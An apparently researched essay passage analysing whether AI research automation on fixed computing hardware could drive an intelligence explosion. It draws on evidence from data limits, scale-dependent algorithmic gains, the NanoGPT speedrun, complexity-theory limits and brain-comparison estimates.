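Some of these limits depend on human supervision, which is declining. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a rise in the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If AI took over all of the research, nobody would need to think up 300 tasks a day. Duplicated ideas and slow experiments would still limit progress, and these limits are the most directly relevant to research on fixed computing power.

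### Data as a second fixed input

An AI system also needs data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a dispute over whether automated researchers could produce that data themselves. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks they could not do so quickly. AI research depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worthwhile and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has carried out. An AI system that learned more from each example would still lack examples of these skills. Companies could record experts at work, but Reed expects this to take months, to fail at first and to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

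Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for training AI models, also reports a shortage of experts. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, his company needs people skilled at such attacks, and there are few to hire.

Davidson replies that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people already do it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs. If AI researchers found a comparably efficient method, it could probably be useful in many fields, with only a little human data needed to check that it worked.

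AI can also generate its own practice material when it can check the answers. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain the present rate of progress after 2028, but recent advances in mathematics and coding have come from models that attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training method and measure the effect, but it suits biology less well because tests there are slower and more expensive. A shortage of data is therefore another reason progress might be narrow.

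Generating data also uses compute, by some guesses around 20 per cent of what AI companies have. When compute is fixed, AI systems that generate their own data to relieve a shortage of data therefore make the shortage of compute worse.

### What a measurement could settle

Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think it is still an open question whether experiments must grow this much. This is the most useful question to settle. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales, but they can already predict some results from very small runs and may get better at it.

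Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of test. In the first, researchers could be given compute budgets of random size to measure how much less they discover with less compute. This would measure the bottleneck directly instead of inferring it from companies' spending. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. The second kind would check whether algorithms that succeed in small runs still succeed in large ones. A full test would require a training run at the frontier, which only a few organisations can afford.

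AI companies could help without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. METR (2026) has proposed measuring the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents, counting all the costs of AI research, including experiment compute. METR tried this measure on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

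Trials like these could probably test the pessimistic estimates borrowed from factories, but it would be hard to use them to narrow Davidson's range. If a trial multiplied labour by ten and held compute fixed, the CES function with equal weights implies that research would go 2.4 times as fast if ρ were −0.4, 2.8 times as fast if it were −0.2, and 3.2 times as fast if it were 0. The last two results would be hard to tell apart in a small trial, even though research could never exceed 32 times its original speed if ρ were −0.2 and would have no maximum speed if ρ were 0.

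## Whether algorithms keep improving when computers do not grow

Researchers have made AI software far more efficient while their computers were also growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If larger computers caused part of the efficiency gain, software would improve more slowly on a fixed machine, even with the same researchers and number of experiments.

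### Scale-dependent innovation

An innovation is scale-dependent if the share of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run. For example, a new method might save 10 per cent of the compute in a small run and 90 per cent in a large one, with the saving rising smoothly in between.

| Operations with the old method | Operations with the new method | Saving | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
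| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 10% | 1.1-fold |
| 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 70% | 3.3-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 90% | 10-fold |

If a company moved from the first row to the last over several years, its advantage over the old method would grow ninefold. An observer might call this steady software progress, although nobody had invented anything since the start. On a fixed machine, the company would gain only once, when it adopted the new method.

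*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, a large fixed computing budget may allow much more improvement than a small one. An intelligence explosion on fixed computing power would presumably start on some of the world's largest machines, where new methods could still greatly reduce the computing power needed. But past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to what happens once the machines stop growing, and researchers might miss the best methods in small tests.

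Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise AI capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. On fixed hardware, capabilities would rise until better algorithms needed more compute than was available, and further improvements to the algorithms would then have no effect.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, which remove one component of a model to see what it contributes. The components included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers during training), the method of encoding word order and the normalisation that keeps those numbers in a stable range. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together,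 including the switch to a new type of network, made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

To look for effects of scale, the researchers then trained models of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and fitted this formula:

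loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so a tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the loss above 1.9 for a Transformer and 14 per cent for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with compute, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments and, by extrapolation, to 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Transformers with and without the later refinements had nearly the same exponent, so those refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

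The other scale-dependent change was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule replaced an earlier rule that used too little data for large models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this gave a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023, but they did not test it. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

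The total is very uncertain, because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes account for the larger share of the total across that range. The result also depends on how well the LSTMs' settings were chosen, and few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs.

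Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold over the whole period for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

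By that estimate, progress would have been half as fast on fixed computers. But nearly all of the progress that would still have happened came from the arrival of the Transformer. Gundlach reports in a later post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, that the study implies only a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, when Transformers were already in use. This is about 30 per cent a year, far too slow to look like the start of an explosion unless automated researchers sped it up enormously.

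The 88 per cent may understate how much scale matters. The largest supposedly scale-independent gain in the study was twofold and came from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites two other studies in which this gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

A smaller study by Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes their tests of several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way of relating the words in a text to one another) together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory,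 gave no gain in training at this size, although several large models use it. From other research, the team estimated that the Transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain, and they attributed perhaps 99 per cent of historical gains to methods that need a lot of compute.

Josephson's figure of 99 per cent is weaker evidence than Gundlach's 88 per cent, because Josephson's team tested only one model size and relied on other people's papers to decide which methods depended on scale. The percentages also depend on how gains are measured. On a logarithmic scale, a 50-fold gain accounts for 76 per cent of the combined effect and a 3.5-fold gain for 24 per cent.

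Josephson also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made rapid progress despite being short of chips. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. DeepSeek gained most from methods that work best at large scale, which fits the idea that a large computer can benefit from them even if it never grows.

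### The contribution of better data

In an Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress, Anson Ho noted that his own estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year was hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks methods whose benefits depend on scale explain part of this discrepancy, and better data may explain most of it.

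Ho relies on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, whose essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) credits recent gains largely to data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Improving the data could keep working even if computing power stayed fixed. Ho's example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with the same compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. He calculates from such comparisons that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

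Comparisons of training compute usually leave out the compute used to make the data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, using 3 per cent of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without raising the best performance the machine can reach. The savings could still free compute for research.

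Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year. Multiplying the separate gains would predict a much larger combined gain of 44 times, although Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent.

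Their result is evidence that progress can continue at fixed compute, though perhaps not for long. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, which people can filter only so many times. Small models also benefit most from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text. Forethought mentions research suggesting that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that many innovations in model design mattered because they made very large training runs work, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

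Gundlach disagrees with part of their interpretation. He thinks much of the apparent gain came from using data better, for example by training on more text instead of repeating the same text many times, and that better data quality contributed only about a two- to fourfold gain. The disagreement matters less when computing power is fixed, because using data better and using better data both count as algorithmic improvement. Automated researchers could probably speed up either kind of work, as Ryan Greenblatt noted in response to Patel and Han, because they could try different data and measure the results.

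### Corrections in both directions

Ho's review changes the estimates of r, the returns to research, in opposite directions. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold as some earlier estimates assumed, r is about twice as high. But the usual estimates leave out the effect of ever larger training runs, and accounting for that effect lowers r on fixed compute.

Forethought's comparison gives a rough size for the second correction. If progress at fixed compute is half as fast, r is half as high, and the two corrections almost cancel. This result deserves little weight, because the tenfold figure is a guess that includes data and later stages of training, and the halving is extrapolated from a study of older methods. Davidson and Houlden had already made a similar allowance when they cut r from 3 to 1.7.

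Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though not impossible. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 per cent, within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent for a gain of that size. Fixed computing power could allow that much progress through many scale-independent improvements or a few methods that work exceptionally well at that scale. Ho suspects that both are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Much more capable AI researchers might still find them.

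Forethought is also uncertain because new methods may become discoverable only when computers reach a certain size. Progress would then seem slow on a small fixed machine whose possibilities people had already explored, but it could be fast on a much larger one. For example, an explosion that began after training runs had grown from 10²⁷ to 10³² operations might use methods that nobody can discover today. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers may be one such method. It has probably produced the largest recent gain in AI performance and seems to work badly on small models, but nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale.

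### New software on old computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, a problem that arises, for example, in checking chip designs. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III with 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems that three old and three new solvers solved.

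| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

Two decades of better software helped the old computer more than two decades of better hardware would have. But counting the distinct problems solved by at least one solver in each group, new software on the old computer and old software on the new computer both solved 124. By either measure, new software made the old computer far more useful.

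The new software also solved 111 more problems than the old software on the new computer, but only 41 more on the old one. This looks like scale dependence, though the number of solved problems is not a direct measure of efficiency. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. The experiment shows what an old computer can do with software developed on better ones, but not whether people could have developed that software on the old computer.

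Tests at a fixed level of performance have a similar limitation. OpenAI measured how much compute later image-recognition methods needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, and found a 44-fold reduction. Larger training runs could not inflate this figure, but the researchers who invented those methods had access to ever larger computers. A fixed target can also miss methods that help only at a larger scale.

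A comparable figure can be worked out for language models. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying he could train a model slightly better than the largest GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. According to Gundlach's post, computing became about ten times cheaper over that period, which leaves roughly a 60-fold gain from better software and data, or 1.8-fold a year.

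### A speed contest on fixed hardware

Since 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the main track, the model has about 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a long pause in 2025. Later results come from competitors' posts.

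| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| May 2026 | 1 minute 21 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

The record time halved about every two months at first, then only about once in the 14 months to March 2026. The slowdown was uneven, as the record barely moved for half a year and then fell quickly again. By May 2026, however, even small improvements took a lot of work. Three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they cut 0.6 seconds from the record, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

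The early pace also overstates how quickly people were inventing new techniques. METR classified the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work another 3 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants first used up ideas the field had built up over years, and then had to find their own.

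To correct for this, Gundlach treats the contest as a record of progress from 2019 to 2026. He gets a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months, with data and model size fixed. His study of the LSTM and the Transformer implies a similar rate for models of this size, though he admits the close match is suspicious. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the contest suggests a 6.8-fold gain and the study 2.85-fold. He thinks some of the difference comes from tricks that work only in the contest, and some from real innovations the study missed.

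### AI agents in the contest

AI agents have competed too. Four of the 77 records credit both an AI system and a person, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, much like most recent human entries. One system found a setting that the program had been ignoring for months without anyone noticing. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive Superintelligence had lowered the record by 3 per cent, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

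METR also ran a controlled trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR roughly estimates that each 1 per cent of human progress costs $2,500, so people could have achieved about 4 per cent with $10,000.

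Results like these depend heavily on the starting point. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude can make training code about 52 times faster. Such a large speedup is little evidence of continuing progress, because nobody could repeat it on code that contestants had already spent two years improving.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a test of two agents on a different version of the task. They could change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and had to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods but depended on people's published ideas. When the instructions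 required original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

A follow-up trial with newer models and no internet access shows more clearly how gains change over time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. It saved 280 steps on the first day and only 284 more over the next week or so.

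Returns diminished quickly for each model, but more capable models got much further in the same time. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap, Opus 4.8 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 8 per cent. These differences matter because an intelligence explosion would replace each AI researcher with a better one as the easy gains ran out. It is unclear how much of Fable 5's lead came from better research. A newer model may have seen more of the relevant methods in training, and Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

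### From the contest to the frontier

Some of the contest's results carry over to larger models. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the third record, later helped to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models. Gundlach reports that the contest's improvements save nearly as much on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on one with 124 million. But that is only a twelvefold difference in size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the tricks to work on larger models. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

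The opposite error is to miss methods that help only large models, and it is harder to detect. In a contest on small models, contestants would discard a method that slowed down their runs even if it would have saved 90 per cent of the compute at the frontier. Josephson points out that AI companies can partly avoid this problem, because their "small" experiments may use hundreds of chips. A fixed stock of computers would still allow experiments of that size.

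A frontier company with fixed computing power could run very few full-size tests compared with entrants in the speed contest. The contest fixes the hardware for each training run but not the number of attempts, and Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 attempts in two weeks. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent only about ten times as much on all its research compute in 2024 as on the final training runs of its released models. Researchers at that scale have to choose most of their methods from smaller experiments, and how well they can do this would largely determine how fast software improves when computing power is fixed.

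## How much intelligence a fixed computer could hold

Software on a fixed computer must eventually stop improving, however fast it improves, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Each bit of memory is either 0 or 1, so a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible contents, and every program that fits on the machine is one of them. If each program is scored on the same intelligence test, with the same running time and the same information from outside, there must be a highest score. No series of redesigns can beat that score, so intelligence on such a machine can never become infinite.

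That much is certain, but it does not show how high the best score is. A million H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, together hold about 6 × 10¹⁷ bits, so the number of possible memory contents has about 190 million billion digits. Nearly all of those contents would be useless as programs. The best one might be slightly better than the first AI systems that can do AI research, or it might be further above people than people are above worms. The argument holds in either case, so the dispute is about how far away the limit is.

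The best program may also be impossible to find in practice. A computer could in principle find it by trying every program, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that nobody could actually carry out that search. Candidates are hard to judge too, because a new version may be better at chess and worse at poker. An AI system would also have to devise tests for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do.

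Some kinds of self-improvement run out almost at once. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites programs to make them faster. If it rewrites itself, the first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes it would find nothing left to improve. AI researchers can make many kinds of improvement, not just one, so their limit is probably further away, but how much further depends on how much those improvements help.

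### Problems that stay hard

Computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives one reason to expect a nearby limit. Yampolskiy points out that computers have already solved some problems completely, such as draughts, and that others have no general solution. For a third group, which includes many problems in scheduling and route planning, every known exact method takes enormously more steps as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that no fast exact method exists. Yampolskiy argues that better answers to these problems will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence, in which case a machine with fixed computing power would soon stop improving at them.

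If the number of operations doubles each time a problem grows by one unit, a machine that performs 10²¹ operations per second can solve a problem of size 94 in a year. Software a million times more efficient would raise that limit only to 114.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to this kind of argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Fichte and colleagues' tests of solvers for SAT, another standard hard problem, are further evidence against Yampolskiy's claim about hardware. Newer solvers solved far more of the test problems than older ones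 on the same 1999 computer.

Gwern adds that complexity theory leaves out constant factors by design. As problems grow, two programs may slow down in the same way even though one is always a thousand times faster. Human brains presumably face the same limits as computers, so an AI system could surpass people just by having better rules of thumb. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit.

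A slightly better AI system could also matter a great deal without being far more intelligent, as with the tiny lead that Hutter imagined in a society of near-perfect minds. In chess, for example, the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against Carlsen at his peak. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

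Gwern also discusses an early argument by Ramez Naam, who assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself. In a more careful version of Naam's model, each further gain in intelligence takes more computation than the last. Gwern answers that the AI would obtain more computers, and he doubts that an AI unable to do so could be very intelligent. If computing power is fixed, the AI would have to find more efficient methods instead, and the model includes no estimate of how many there are.

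### Mahoney's theorem

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed a more abstract limit, based on algorithmic complexity, which Yudkowsky defines in *Complexity and Intelligence* as the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A million sevens have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

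The theorem holds because, if each program writes the next without outside help, anyone can reproduce the nth program by running the first one and counting the versions. The first program and the number n therefore completely describe the nth program, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. After a million versions, the latest program is only about 20 bits more complex than the first.

But a program can become much more able without becoming much more complex, because this measure ignores running time. AlphaZero started with a learning program, the rules of Go and some random numbers, and everything it learned followed from them. If a short program generated the random numbers, the complexity of the whole system barely rose, even as its play went from random to far above the best humans. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out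 more generally that a program could in theory simulate any machine it can build, but the machine may run much faster than the simulation.

The same reply works against another proof that Yampolskiy sketches. If a program can write a better program that solves some harder problem, it could already have solved the problem by writing the better program and running it, so writing it does not make the original program more intelligent. That conclusion holds only if time does not matter. A program that needs a century to work out a method and one that already has it can both solve the problem, but only the second is useful to someone who needs the answer this year.

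Mahoney's theorem also covers a narrower process than AI research. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces an email exchange in which Mahoney stipulated that a self-improving program uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start, so he did not count machine learning or human education as self-improvement. An AI company with fixed computing power could still collect new data. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is probably very far from all the limits he reviews, so a process that must eventually stop could still seem to produce superintelligence.

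### The distance from the brain

The theoretical limits do not establish how far AI software could improve, so Davidson and Houlden estimated this by comparing AI with the human brain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain running for 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the lower of the two figures that Hutter cites. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, or 10,000 times as many, and that the trained AI does as much work per operation as a human expert. A machine that took nearly four months to train this AI could perform the operations in a human lifetime of learning in about 17 minutes.

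By this comparison, the AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Davidson and Houlden call this a toy calculation and say the gap could be anywhere from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1 million.

The brain is not the limit either, so they list ways in which a learning system might improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the same ability | 10 to 100,000 times |
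| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

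Most of this is guesswork. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked various people how learning might improve beyond the brain's level and how large they guessed the gains would be, then asked others to review the results. He accepted that the range should be much wider, which would make both a very dramatic explosion and a small one more likely. The largest measured gain the paper cites is a reduction of only two orders of magnitude, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

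The largest item in the table is especially doubtful. It comes from the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 pieces of training text for each parameter of a language model. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, but at one piece of data per second it receives only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network with more data could match a human using about 30,000 times less computation. That is roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, only about three times what Patel and Han used for the largest of their small text models, which were nowhere near human ability.

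Davidson and Houlden avoid this conclusion by treating the gains as a way to make AI more capable with the same training compute, rather than to reach human ability with less. But even a real saving at the human level does not show how much more the same computer could achieve above that level. That part of the estimate matters most for an explosion and has the least evidence behind it.

It is also unclear whether AI has been closing the gap with the brain. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years. He thinks companies have mostly given them broader and better data. If he is right, a lot of improvement may still be possible, but we can't infer much from recent progress about how quickly AI researchers could achieve it.

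### Byrnes's brain in a box

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a much larger and more sudden gain from one discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm spread across 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain fits into a fairly small genome. That same design, unmodified, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

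Byrnes guesses that an AI based on similar principles could think at human level and speed on something like one gaming graphics chip. He thinks training it would take 1,000 times less compute than training language models did in 2022. Using GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations as the benchmark, that would be about 2 × 10²² operations, or 500,000 times less than Davidson and Houlden assume for their automated researcher. He expects that turning such an AI into a superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work after it first did anything impressive.

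If Byrnes is right, existing data centres could hold intelligence far above the human level. A million chips could run about a million human-level minds, or fewer minds that are larger and faster. Byrnes also thinks AI minds could be better motivated than people and could directly share what they learn. He expects the change to take no more than two years, even if the AI never improves itself. His scenario would therefore contradict Hutter's doubt about explosions on fixed computers, but it would not support the idea of an accelerating loop.

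To defend its compute figure, the essay relies on an earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which argues that the human brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI needs. Nobody knows precisely how much computation the brain does, and the bound also depends on engineers finding an algorithm about as good as the brain's.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the new kind of AI would first appear in a weak form, perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. People would run it on large clusters, and it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Byrnes had compared his scenario to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to go far beyond it. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300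 times more compute for that last stage. On a fixed machine that was already fully used, better software would have to make up the difference.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) disputes the idea that human learning points to an algorithm that needs far less computation. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. But the child has also had years of sight, sound and touch, and a brain with about 150 trillion synapses. Larger networks need fewer examples, though they need more computation for each one. Other ways to learn from less data also take more computation. One program, EfficientZero V2, beat the human average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, but it used extra computation to plan ahead and re-examine its past games.

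The post concludes that most ways to match human learning would take more computation than today's leading models use, and that nobody is likely to train a human-level AI on hardware less than 1,000 times as powerful as the best gaming chip. Its conclusions about the chips needed to run the finished model are more tentative.

Byrnes replied that his figure depends mainly on how much computation the brain does, not on how little data it needs. He added that people born deaf and blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all the sensory data others receive. His first point also applies to Davidson and Houlden, who compare numbers of operations. The brain's large size may explain why it can learn from little data, but if its lifetime total really is 10²⁴ operations, its efficient use of computation still needs another explanation.

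### Progress under a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of the limit to simulate what would happen after AI took over all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the initial jump in speed (at most 32-fold), the starting returns to research (r) and the distance to the limit from their estimated ranges. In each run, r fell steadily as software improved and reached zero at the limit.

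The simulation's results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace. One such year is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, from better software and more hardware together. In the simulation, software alone had to produce that rise. The probability of at least three years of progress within 12 months was about 60 per cent, and the probability of at least ten was about 20 per cent.

These probabilities do not show that progress would accelerate after the takeover. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. If the takeover made software progress six times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, those six years of software progress would take one year. The table compares the simulation with this constant-pace calculation.

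| Progress achieved | Probability in the simulation | Constant speed-up needed | Probability of an initial speed-up that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 57% | 6 times | 60% |
| 10 years within one year | 18% | 20 times | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 18 times | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 60 times | 0% |

The one-year results are almost what the initial jump would produce without later acceleration. In the simulation, runs that speed up and runs that slow down apparently balance out. The four-month results depend on acceleration, because the initial jump is never large enough to compress ten years into four months.

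Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, well before software reaches its limit. Since r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit, the share of the distance to the limit covered when acceleration ends is 1 − 1/r, where r is the starting value. The last column below assumes that the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range.

| Starting value of r | Share of the distance covered when acceleration ends | Gain in training efficiency by then |
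|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | none | none |
| 1.2 | 17% | about 70-fold |
| 2.4 | 58% | about 2.6 million-fold |
| 3.6 | 72% | about 90 million-fold |

With the median value of 1.2, the runaway would be brief and weak. By the time it ended, progress would be less than a third faster than just after the takeover. Software would keep improving after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

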